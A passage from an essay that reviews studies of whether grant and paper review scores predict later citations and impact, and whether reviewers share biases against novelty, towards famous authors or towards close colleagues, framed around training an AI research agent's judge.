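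Erosheva and colleagues found some evidence that reviewers distinguish better among weak applications than among strong ones. In their data, reliability was slightly above zero for the worst-scoring half and zero for the best-scoring half. But they split the applications by the same scores they used to measure reliability, so this is suggestive at most. Agreement data don't settle Price's question. The better test is whether the applications that reviewers liked produced better research.

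### Do better scores lead to better results?

The largest test of this kind found that grant scores do predict results. In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Li and Agha followed 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. Each application had a percentile score, which ranked it against others that the same review committee considered, with 0 as the best. The funded applications averaged 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.2. Li and Agha counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those publications up to 2013, and related patents.

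A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 18.6% fewer citations and 14.6% fewer publications. These raw figures could be misleading, because older grants have had more time to collect citations, and papers in some fields are cited more than those in others. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19.6% fewer citations and 8.8% fewer publications.

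Reviewers might still have been rewarding applicants with good records, who would go on to do well whatever they proposed. Scores like that would be of little use to an agent choosing between its own ideas. When Li and Agha controlled for applicants' past publications and citations, the difference in citations fell to 15.2%. Also controlling for their qualifications, experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity reduced it only to 14.8%. About three quarters of the association therefore remained, so the scores contained information that wasn't in the applicant's CV. Some of that information may still have been about the applicant, such as a reputation that publication counts don't capture, but at least part of it probably came from the proposal.

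Scores were better at predicting highly influential work than average work. A score one standard deviation worse went with 22.1% fewer publications among the most cited 0.1% for their year, and about 14% fewer patents. Compared with applications near the 10th percentile, those with the best scores, near 0, led to about twice as many of these top publications as expected from the average grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, scores made almost no difference. Scores also had no clear relationship with the number of publications in the least cited 20%. At least among funded grants, reviewers seem to have been better at finding potential hits than at screening out projects that would have little influence.

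Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A random grant with more citations than the median had a better score than a random grant with fewer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even among the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

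### Why the two analyses differ

The two studies' results are compatible because Li and Agha asked whether grants with better scores do better on average, while Fang and colleagues asked how well a score predicts what an individual grant will produce. Citations vary so much between grants that the answers can be very different. The median grant in Li and Agha's sample had 116 citations, the mean was 291, and the standard deviation was 574.

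In Fang and colleagues' data, citations fell by 9.6 for every percentile point within the top 20 percentiles. A grant at the 5th percentile would therefore have 96 more citations on average than one at the 15th. That difference is a third of the mean for all grants, but it is small compared with the spread among grants that have the same score. The correlation between score and citations is only about 0.09, so scores explain about 1% of the variation in citations (0.09 squared).

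Range restriction weakens the correlation further. If citations were related to scores in the same way among lower-ranked applications, a correlation of 0.09 within the top 20% would correspond to about 0.19 across all applications, again assuming bell curves, which is still weak. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no correlation between scores and publications, but its sample of just over 400 renewal grants would miss a true correlation of 0.09 more often than not. They also cite a study of 1,492 heart and lung grants that found no correlation after correcting for many other variables, a result that is harder to attribute to chance.

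The two teams also differed in whether they accounted for the year of each award. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH became more selective. Newer grants therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, which could create a correlation even if reviewers had no insight. Li and Agha's main results avoid this problem because they compare grants from the same committee and year. Fang and colleagues raise the problem but could not adjust for award year. They also point out that the NIH often cuts the budgets of grants it funds despite a poor score, which could make those projects less productive.

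*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that, taken together, the findings may mean reviewers can identify the top 2% of applications and the weak ones, but can't rank those between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, where most funding decisions fall. This fits Li and Agha's finding that the relationship between scores and results is steepest near the top. But the evidence for a sharp break at 2% is thin. Fang and colleagues tested whether grants at each score had significantly more citations than grants at every worse score, and only those with scores of 2 or better passed. Even if citations declined steadily from scores of 3 to 20, grants in that range could fail the test because those with neighbouring scores would differ too little.

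The top 2% might also owe some of their success to fame. Well-known scientists get more credit for the same work, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. If reviewers favour famous applicants and other scientists cite them more, scores will predict citations even if neither reflects the quality of the idea. Li and Agha's results changed little when they added controls for experience and institution, which counts against fame as the main explanation but doesn't rule out its effect among a few stars at the very top.

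Such a weak signal is more useful to someone who can run many projects. Fang and colleagues propose that the NIH could save reviewers' time by awarding grants at random within the top 20%. But a funder with thousands of grants would then lose any real improvement in average results that the scores could provide. A company running thousands of automated projects could likewise gain from following expert scores, even if they were usually wrong about individual projects. A laboratory that can fund only one of two good proposals would gain very little.

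### The projects that nobody funded

Both analyses cover only applications that the NIH funded. Li and Agha excluded the rest because a grant itself helps a researcher publish, so any advantage of funded projects over unfunded ones could come from the money rather than the reviewers' judgement. This meant they couldn't check directly whether the NIH rejects projects with great potential. They thought this unlikely, since better scores went with better results among the funded grants.

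This is a reasonable guess about ordinary projects, but it assumes that the pattern continues among applications that reviewers disliked. That assumption is least safe for unusual ideas, which reviewers may reject for reasons that don't apply to the proposals they fund. About 1% of the grants in the sample had scores worse than 50 and were funded because NIH staff made exceptions for them. Among these, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. Li and Agha take this as a sign that staff can find promising projects that reviewers underrated. Because staff chose these grants carefully, their success shows that reviewers rejected some good applications, but not how many.

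Funders can rarely find out how a rejected project would have turned out, because an unfunded project often never happens. If the researcher does carry it out, it may be years later, with less money and a different plan. Anyone who trained an agent on grant decisions and their results would have the same problem. They would know which funded projects succeeded, but have almost no data on the projects reviewers wrongly rejected.

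## What became of the papers that reviewers rejected?

A rejected paper is easier to track than an unfunded project because it already exists and its authors usually submit it elsewhere. If reviewers often reject papers that later shape their fields, an agent trained on their verdicts would learn to avoid some of the best ideas. Nearly all the follow-up studies measure success by citations, which leave out part of what makes research valuable but don't depend on the original reviewers' opinions.

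### The 2014 NeurIPS submissions seven years later

In 2021 Cortes and Lawrence looked up all the papers submitted to the 2014 conference, not only those that two committees had judged. They found citation counts for the 414 papers presented there. They searched for the 1,264 rejected papers by contact author and similar title, and found 680. Of these, 427 had appeared at other conferences or in journals, and the rest were preprints or PDFs on the web. Cortes and Lawrence used the logarithm of each citation count so that a few heavily cited papers wouldn't dominate the results.

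Among the accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and log citations was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so the true correlation could easily be zero. Among the rejected papers it was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Some rejected papers had thousands of citations, and the most cited had more than all but two of the accepted papers.

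Range restriction would produce some of this difference even if reviewers were equally good at every level. Suppose that scores and log citations follow bell curves, that the conference accepted the top-scoring quarter of papers, and that the relationship between scores and citations is the same at every score level. A correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would then correspond to about 0.29 across all submissions and about 0.15 among the accepted papers. The actual correlation among accepted papers was lower, at 0.051, but sampling error would produce a gap this large about one time in thirteen. The data therefore suggest, but don't establish, that reviewers were worse at ranking good papers.

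The assumptions behind this estimate could be wrong in either direction. Area chairs sometimes accept a paper with mediocre scores because they see special merit in it. If those papers do well, they weaken the correlation among accepted papers even though the scores are informative. On the other hand, the 584 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence couldn't trace probably include many with low scores and few citations. Adding them would probably raise the 0.22 and widen the gap.

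Reviewers also seem to have known more about the accepted papers than their overall scores showed. The conference asked them separately whether each paper could have a major impact, and told them to answer independently of the quality score because a technically strong paper may lead to little further research. Among accepted papers, their answers had a weak but statistically significant correlation of 0.16 with log citations. A developer who wants a learned judge to predict impact should therefore ask experts about impact, though the answers will be noisy. The two committees' impact ratings correlated at only 0.27, about half the correlation between their overall scores.

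Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and attracts citations. If so, the correlation reflects the clarity of the writing more than the choice of problem.

Srinivasan and Morgenstern see a moderate correlation between scores and citations. That description fits all the papers together better than it fits the accepted or rejected papers alone, but Cortes and Lawrence warn against combining the two groups. Accepted papers had higher scores, but they also appeared earlier and at a prominent conference, which could have brought them citations regardless of their quality.

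### The most cited papers that medical journals refused

Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which other journals later published 757, according to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014). The accepted papers received more citations on average than the rejected ones, as Physics Today notes. Among the rejected papers, those that editors had sent to reviewers received more citations than those they had desk-rejected, or turned down without review. So the journals showed some skill, but they rejected the 14 most cited papers.

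This is weaker evidence against the journals than it sounds, because the three of them published only about 8% of all the manuscripts that eventually appeared in print. If they had picked papers by lottery, they would have been expected to get about one of the top 14, and they would have missed all of them about a third of the time. Stopping at 14 is also slightly unfair, because the journals did publish the fifteenth most cited paper, as Clancy points out in *What does peer review know?* One out of fifteen is almost exactly what a lottery would produce on average. There is no sign here that the journals were either prejudiced against outstanding papers or able to recognise them. But fifteen papers are too few to settle the matter, since even journals three times as likely as a lottery to accept a top paper would have published at most one of the fifteen about 11% of the time.

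Editors had desk-rejected 12 of the 14, so reviewers weren't responsible for most of the rejections. *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014), written by the BMJ's executive editor, distinguishes two jobs that people often confuse. Specialist reviewers check whether the authors did the work properly and whether it supports their conclusions, while editors routinely decide whether it is interesting or important enough for the journal's readers. The editors' job is closer to research taste, which makes the 12 desk rejections more relevant to training an agent. But BMJ editors say that they look for influence on clinical practice and breadth of interest, and they don't try to predict citations, so some of their apparent mistakes may have been correct decisions by their own criteria.

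The high number of desk rejections among the top 14 papers is also less surprising given how common desk rejections were overall. Of the 946 rejected manuscripts, 722, or about three quarters, had been desk-rejected by at least one of the three journals. At that rate, about 11 of any 14 rejected manuscripts would have been desk-rejected. Editors have a similarly large role at other leading journals. Those at *Science* turned down about 80% of submissions from 2015 to 2020 without sending them to reviewers, according to the University of Vermont.

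Siler, Lee and Bero also compared reviewers' scores with citations, separately for rejected and accepted papers. Clancy reports a weak positive correlation among 89 papers that the journals rejected after review. Among 40 accepted papers, the correlation was also positive but could have been due to chance. This resembles the NeurIPS pattern, but with only 40 papers, a correlation must exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the study can't show that reviewers were any worse at ranking the accepted papers.

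### Larger samples from economics

Economics is a good field for studying rejected papers because economists usually circulate drafts before publication, so even a paper that no journal accepts can collect citations. Card and DellaVigna studied about 30,000 submissions to four top economics journals, mostly from 2004 to 2013. According to Clancy, papers with better recommendations from reviewers were more likely to be among the most cited 2%. Rejected papers with better recommendations also tended to get more citations, even though they didn't have the advantage of appearing in the journal that reviewed them.

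That result suggests that reviewers can do more than spot bad papers, though most highly recommended papers will still fall outside the top 2% because reviewers highly recommend far more papers than that.

Clancy also describes a study by Teplitskiy and Bakanic that found no relationship between review scores and citations for 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. The sample was too small to detect a correlation below about 0.15, which is roughly the size we would expect among accepted papers because of range restriction. Only about 20% of the positive comments in the reviews and 6% of the negative ones were about the choice of topic. Most addressed the soundness of the argument, made specific criticisms or gave general impressions. If reviews elsewhere are similar, a model trained on them would get many examples of how to criticise a study but few of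 how to choose one.

### How rejection changes the comparison

Reviewers' decisions affect where and when a paper appears, how much its authors revise it and whether anyone sees it at all, so comparing accepted papers with rejected ones is not a fair test of the reviewers.

A prominent journal gives a paper more readers, and scientists tend to cite work from prominent journals more. Acceptance also gets a paper published sooner. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* found that papers rejected by one medical journal appeared on average 8.8 months later than those it accepted. Both effects give accepted papers extra citations, which makes reviewers look better at judging papers than they are.

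Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, judge journals much more favourably than Siler, Lee and Bero do, but their main results have a problem, which is that acceptance itself can increase citations. They asked authors about the history of 10,580 ecology papers. Among papers that moved to a less prominent journal after rejection, only 3.8% received more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. Paine and Fox treat this as a low rate of mistakes. But the papers in the more prominent journal benefited from its readership, so some good papers will have fallen below the median because they were rejected. If the decisions had been random and acceptance had no effect on citations, about half the rejected papers would have exceeded the median. The actual figure is so much lower that the journals probably had some skill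 as well.

Paine and Fox also found that future high-impact papers were 41% as likely as ordinary papers to have been rejected after review, and 23% as likely to have been desk-rejected. This result has the same weakness. They called a submission high-impact if it received more citations than 90% of the papers in the journal that judged it, and rejection makes that harder.

It is fairer to compare a rejected paper with others in the journal that eventually published it. Paine and Fox found that papers resubmitted to a journal of similar standing received 16% fewer citations than the median paper there that had never been rejected. Papers that moved to a more prominent journal received 22% fewer, and those that moved to a much less prominent one received 3% more. These differences are far smaller than you would expect from the 3.8% figure. However, the comparison probably understates reviewers'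 skill, because the second journal's own reviewers would have kept out many of the weaker rejected papers.

In a 2012 study of about 80,000 articles, Calcagno and colleagues found the opposite, that resubmitted papers received more citations than papers accepted by the first journal they were sent to. Paine and Fox point out that this effect was tiny and statistically significant only because the sample was so large. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because among papers in the same journal, an earlier rejection predicts little about citations. Whether the rejected papers receive more or fewer can depend on how much less prestigious that journal is than the one that rejected them. A paper that a leading journal narrowly rejects may be better than most papers in a minor one.

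Resubmitted papers may also do well because they were revised. Authors often use the first reviewers' criticisms to improve a paper before resubmitting it, so the version that gets cited may be better than the one reviewers rejected. A correct rejection would then look like a mistake. Revision may also weaken the correlation between scores and citations among rejected papers, if those with the lowest scores improve the most.

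If the rejected papers that can't be found elsewhere were mostly weak, leaving them out makes the rejected group look better and the reviewers look worse. Cortes and Lawrence couldn't trace 46% of the rejected NeurIPS papers, and 20% of the rejected manuscripts in the study of three medical journals never appeared elsewhere in recognisable form. At the general medicine journal in that study, the 128 accepted papers averaged 8.1 citations over three years, while all submissions, including the unpublished ones, averaged 5.2. Those figures imply that the rejected papers averaged about 5.6 citations if only the published ones are counted, but about 4.1 if all 331 are counted, with the unpublished ones as zero.

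But an abandoned paper may have contained a good idea that its authors gave up because of the rejection. Counting that paper as zero would treat the reviewers' mistake as proof that they were right. Citation records don't show which abandoned papers had good ideas and which deserved to disappear. These mistaken rejections also matter most for an agent, which will usually drop an idea for good when its judge gives it a low score.

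### A test in which the rejected work went ahead

The NIH used extra money from a 2009 economic stimulus law to fund projects that its reviewers' scores would normally have ruled out. Park, Lee and Kim used this rare chance to compare such projects with normally funded ones. According to Clancy, the normally funded projects produced 13% more publications. They also had a 7% chance of producing a publication among the most cited 5%, compared with 4% for the stimulus projects.

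Both groups had grants, so the advantage of acceptance can't explain much of this difference. The difference suggests that reviewers' scores contain real information about unfunded work, but not much. As Clancy notes, Park, Lee and Kim compared all projects above the usual funding line, including the highest-rated proposals, with a batch below it. Projects just above and just below the line probably differed less.

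No one has run a similar test on NeurIPS papers, although the 2014 experiment made a small one possible. The conference presented every paper that either committee accepted, including 43 that the other committee had rejected. Comparing their citations with those of the 22 papers that both committees accepted would remove the effect of acceptance, but with so few papers, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

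### Newer evidence from machine learning

ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, which has made larger follow-ups possible. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tested whether review scores identify papers that change the direction of research. The main measure was how much the ICLR papers that cite a paper differ from the ICLR papers it cites. Across submissions from 2017 to 2025, the correlation between this measure and review scores was at most 0.005 in either direction, and accepted papers did not score significantly higher on the measure than rejected ones.

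Huang's results suggest that ICLR reviewers could not recognise work that would redirect their field, but the measure is questionable. It placed an award-winning paper on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, at only the 26th percentile. It also covered just 62% of submissions. Nearly a quarter of submissions had no matching record in the citation database, and most of these were rejected papers that nobody had posted as preprints. Huang could therefore compare accepted papers only with the rejected papers that could be scored, which makes reviewers look worse if the missing ones were weak. Huang also cites a study by Tran and colleagues of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2020, which found a weak correlation between review scores and ordinary citations. Reviewers may be slightly better at predicting which papers will be popular than which will redirect the field.

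Missing papers are still a problem. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) looked for citation records for 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and found them for 163. Most of the other 69 had been neither accepted nor posted as preprints, so the results apply only to papers that people could read.

Comparing papers that received the same decision avoids the effect of acceptance on citations. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) does this using authors' rankings of their own submissions to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Papers that their authors ranked highly later received more citations than those they ranked low, among both accepted and rejected papers. Differences between famous and unknown authors can't explain this, because each author ranked only their own work. So even the rejected papers differed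 detectably in promise. However, authors may have promoted their favourite papers more, which would make their predictions partly self-fulfilling, and the citation data cover only 16 months.

### Why famous rejections are a poor guide

Stories about rejected classics are common in every field. Gans and Shepherd collected many from leading economists in 1994, including the story of Akerlof's paper on the market for used cars, which three journals rejected before it helped win him a Nobel prize. In machine learning, *The Best Rejected Papers* (Neumann, 2025) lists the RoBERTa language model paper, which ICLR rejected in 2020 and which has since received more than 20,000 citations. In 2018, ICLR also rejected a paper on word representations by Neumann's own team. The team resubmitted it almost unchanged to another conference, where it won the best paper award, so revision can't explain its success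 there.

These cases prove that reviewers can miss important work, but not how often they do. People who compile such lists start with successful papers and look back for rejections. They don't count the papers that deserved rejection, or the classics that the first journal accepted. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which tests an AI reviewer on the 1,000 most cited papers that were rejected and later published, warns that later citations don't prove a rejection was mistaken. Neumann takes the large number of well-cited rejected papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 as a sign that reviewing is getting worse. But ICLR now receives far more submissions, so it would have more such papers even if reviewing hadn't worsened.

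Even informative reviews would reject many papers that later became prominent. The correlation between scores and log citations for all the 2014 NeurIPS submissions was estimated above at about 0.29. Assuming bell curves again, the higher-scoring of two random papers would be the more cited one about 59% of the time. The most cited 2% of the submissions would be about 34 papers, and a conference that accepted the top-scoring quarter would reject about 17 of them. A lottery with the same acceptance rate would reject about 25, so the reviews would be better than chance even though 17 prominent rejections from a single year would look like a scandal.

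By the same calculation, reviewers' scores are safer for discarding papers than for picking the best ones. Discarding the lowest-scoring quarter would lose only about 8% of the future top papers. Keeping only the highest-scoring 5% would capture about one in six of them, more than three times as many as chance, but would still miss most. This difference arises even though the calculation assumes that reviewers judge strong and weak papers equally well. If Cortes and Lawrence are right that scores reveal less about good papers than about weak ones, picking the best would be even harder. An agent could therefore use verdicts of this quality to drop its weakest ideas while losing few good ones, but if it pursued only the few that scored highest, it would usually leave its best idea untested.

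## Do experts share the same errors?

Nearly all experts may make some of the same mistakes. The estimates so far of how many good papers reviewers wrongly reject have treated mistakes mostly as bad luck, which a second set of reviewers might correct. Shared mistakes matter more than disagreement for training an agent, because collecting more verdicts reduces the noise in a learned judge but makes it reproduce a shared bias more precisely.

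If two committees disagree about a paper, one must be wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree. Hesselberg and colleagues compare reviewing to taking someone's temperature twice, where readings 3 °C apart would be useless. A faulty thermometer can also give two matching readings that are both too high. An agent trained on the verdicts of Cortes and Lawrence's two reference-counting committees would learn to write long bibliographies.

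A second opinion is therefore not enough to reveal a shared bias. Researchers have looked for three biases in particular: against novel work, in favour of famous authors, and for or against work close to the reviewer's own.

### Novel ideas

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. The 142 evaluators, all accomplished medical researchers, each scored about 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for impact. They didn't know who had written the proposals or what other evaluators thought. An expert rating an agent's proposals would be doing almost the same job.

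A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical subject terms, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of possible pairs of those terms that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64), a gap as large as the standard deviation of all the scores. This estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, but scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

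Averaging scores makes such a penalty more decisive. After allowing for harsh evaluators and for differences between proposals, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.7, so the penalty was about 1.6 times the noise in one score. Averaging 14 scores cuts the noise to about 0.45, which makes the penalty nearly six times the noise. Evaluators also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so a developer who checked their agreement before training a judge would not detect the penalty.

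The evidence that the penalty for novelty is a mistake is weaker. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, but the proposals' novelty was not randomized. They controlled for topic, length, the applicant's publications and many other factors, which left 689 usable scores. With about 14 scores per proposal, these cover only about 50 proposals, so a few novel but poor ones could account for much of the effect. They also accept that novel ideas may have worse prospects on average, in which case the low scores would be fair.

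Even if expert judgments are fair on average, they could still lead an agent away from the biggest successes. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations to 1,056,936 papers from 2001 for 14 years. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. Only 11% of papers made any new combination. Citation counts varied 15% more among papers in the top 1% of their field for novelty than among comparable papers with no new combinations. These highly novel papers also had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited. That raises the chance from about 1% to 1.4%, so almost all of them still were not among the most cited. An expert could be right to expect a typical novel project to disappoint, but rejecting all such projects could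 lose a disproportionate share of breakthroughs.

Wang and colleagues also found that journals publishing highly novel papers had impact factors (average citations per paper) 18% lower than journals publishing comparable papers. They take this as a sign that leading journals resist novel work. But their data covered only published papers, and those papers' authors may have chosen less prominent journals themselves.

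*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) had data on rejected manuscripts too, and reached the opposite conclusion. It covered 27,323 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. Its measure of novelty was also based on unusual combinations of journals in the reference list. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth.

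Editors accounted for most of this preference. Reviewers were roughly neutral overall, although those at the physics journals were 5.8 points more likely to recommend the most novel fifth than the least novel. Among papers that reviewers at *Cell* liked equally, the editors accepted the most novel fifth 18.1 points more often. Developers who want a judge that favors novel papers might therefore do better using editors' decisions than reviewers' scores, at least from journals like *Cell*.

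The journals were also more likely to accept papers that drew on familiar combinations of sources. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how common the typical combination in each paper's reference list was, and the most conventional fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points higher than the least conventional. Papers did best if they placed one unusual combination within a familiar literature. Those that cited an unusually wide range of journals did worse.

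Missing manuscripts are a problem here, as they were in the studies of rejected papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published versions, and about half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected are missing from the analysis. If novel papers were more likely than others to be missing after a rejection, the remaining sample would make the journals look more willing to accept novel papers than they were.

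Both results could be right, because one concerns proposals and the other finished papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which evaluators doubt surprising ideas at first. Results can overcome those doubts in a finished paper, but a proposal has no results yet. Evaluators who value surprises and judge fairly could therefore favour novel papers and still turn down novel proposals. An agent choosing what to study is at the proposal stage, so Boudreau and colleagues' experiment is the better guide, even though it is much smaller.

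Experts' caution about novel ideas may therefore be reasonable when they review grants but wrong when they judge an agent's proposals. A reviewer deciding whether to fund three years of salaries and equipment should want good odds of success. If an agent can test the same idea in an afternoon, a 5% chance of success may be enough to justify trying it. Experts who rate an agent's proposals need to know how much time and money each test would take, or they may apply standards they learned from expensive research.

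### Famous authors

It is easier to show that fame biases reviewers, because an experimenter can change only the name on a paper. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) did this with a finance manuscript by two of the team: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, since a famous name in the invitation could affect who agreed to review.

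| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Accept or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers also answered six questions about the paper, and Smith's name raised their ratings on all of them. One question, whether the subject was worth investigating, is close to a pure question of research taste. The value of a subject doesn't depend on who studies it, although a reviewer who can't check every step might reasonably trust an author with a strong record. Inoua's name had a smaller effect. Compared with the anonymous version, it significantly lowered ratings of the paper's novelty and of the support for its conclusions, but not ratings of whether the subject was worth investigating.

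The experiment used one paper at one journal, with about the largest possible difference in fame, so ordinary differences in reputation probably matter less. Broader evidence from 21,535 papers at 71 computer science conferences points in the same direction. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* reports that researchers new to a conference contributed a smaller share of its papers where reviewers could see authors' names, after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. Conferences that hide names may also differ in other ways.

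However, experts don't share every bias that people suspect. To test for race and gender bias, the team behind Forscher and colleagues' data gave the 48 NIH applications invented names that readers would associate with white or black men or women. The team found no bias in the reviews, according to The Scientist's *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review*, but members warned that there could still be bias elsewhere in the grant process.

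Fame can affect an agent's training even though the agent's own proposals don't carry a famous name. Suppose a developer trains a judge model on old reviews by experts who knew who had written each paper. Famous groups have favourite topics, methods and ways of writing, and their papers would have received higher scores partly because of the names. The judge model could learn to treat those topics and that style as signs of quality, even if the developer deletes the names before training. Hiding names helps only if it is done before the experts review the papers.

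### Work close to the reviewer's own

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Specialists also have the most at stake in such projects. One NIH reviewer, quoted in Li's work on grant committees, admitted to thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

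The details here come from an earlier draft, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), which analysed almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Good scientists receive more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. Permanent members of NIH committees have more influence than temporary ones, so Li instead compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members.

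Li also measured the quality of applications that the NIH rejected, which Li and Agha's later study of funded grants could not do. Applicants for large NIH grants have often done much of the work already, and Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) explains that they tend to publish it even if they don't get the money. Li matched applications to these papers and counted their citations, excluding papers that appeared late enough for the grant to have helped. This measures the work already done better than the work still to come, but it is available for both funded and rejected applications.

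Each additional permanent committee member who was close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. Committees with at least one permanent member close to the applicant were also over 50% more sensitive to the application's quality. The gain in information outweighed the bias. Li estimated that if committees had treated applicants who were close to a member like any others, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%.

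Closeness had the opposite effect in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, where evaluators whose publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did. The school assigned proposals at random, so closeness must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. That is plausible, but the experiment had no data on how the projects turned out, so the specialists may have been too harsh.

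The two studies measured different kinds of closeness. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were, and Li measured whether the reviewers had cited them. The medical school's evaluators saw only the idea. Perhaps specialists are generous to colleagues whose work they use and strict about ideas in their own subject, though nobody has tested both in the same experiment. If that explanation is right, showing specialists anonymous proposals would remove much of the favouritism while still using their knowledge.

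Closeness doesn't always produce a shared bias. If a developer recruits judges from many fields and assigns proposals at random, each proposal will be close to some judges and far from others, and most of the effect will average out. A shared bias is more of a danger when the panel comes from a single school of thought. If eight out of ten judges work on the same approach, their attitude towards it, whether generous or harsh, becomes the panel's attitude. Such a panel may agree closely, but Hesselberg and colleagues warn that very high agreement can mean that reviewers are too alike to notice what the others miss.

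### Do citations escape these biases?

Citations reflect some of the same biases as peer review, because the people who cite papers are largely the people who review them. Citations might seem to avoid reviewers' prejudices because they come from thousands of people over many years, and Tong and colleagues train models on them for much the same reason.

Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first three years after publication, but more likely from the fourth year onwards. Moderately novel papers had no significant advantage until at least the ninth year. Developers who want training data on current topics have to use recent papers, whose citation counts are the least fair to novel work. Waiting 14 years to count citations, as Wang and colleagues did, would mean training a model in 2026 on papers from 2012.

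Even with 14 years of data, highly novel papers were more likely to be top-cited only in fields other than their own. A developer would normally look for expert judges in a paper's home field, but those experts may be the last to see its value. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend against relying on reviewers from a single discipline.

A paper's citations also depend on how many papers are published on its topic. Suppose two equally useful papers each have a 2% chance of being cited by any later paper on their topic. If one topic produces 5,000 papers a year and the other 200, the first paper will collect 100 citations a year and the second 4. Tong and colleagues compare papers only with others from the same field and year, which removes broad differences between fields such as biology and mathematics, but not differences between fashionable and neglected topics within a field.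 An agent trained on citations would learn to choose fashionable topics, even though one more project may add least where thousands of people are already working.

Fame probably attracts both good reviews and citations, so the Matthew effect could explain part of the success of the top-scoring NIH grants. So could fashion, or any other preference that reviewers and citing authors share.

A correlation between scores and citations can therefore exaggerate how good reviewers are. For all submissions to the 2014 NeurIPS conference, that correlation was estimated earlier at about 0.29. Suppose that scores and log citations depend equally strongly on a common factor. If that factor is entirely the real value of the papers, scores correlate with value at 0.54. If it is half value and half fashion, the correlation with value drops to 0.38, and if it is all fashion, to zero. Scores and citations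 correlate at 0.29 in all three cases, so we can't tell from citation data which is true.

Citations can reveal reviewers' bias only if the people who cite don't share it, or lose it sooner than reviewers do. Li could detect favouritism towards close colleagues because other scientists didn't have the same ties to them. In Wang and colleagues' data, novel papers gained citations slowly, which shows that citing authors eventually correct some of their early neglect.

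Citations measure how often later authors found a paper worth mentioning. That has some value, since research that nobody uses rarely achieves much. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that it leaves out adoption by industry, influence on public policy and public understanding. Citations probably also undervalue negative results that save other laboratories from a dead end, because people who drop an approach don't usually write a paper about it. Simple counts miss indirect influence too. Wang and colleagues found that, among papers with equal numbers of citations, highly novel ones had 26% higher odds of being cited by a later hit paper.

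### Which biases can developers correct?

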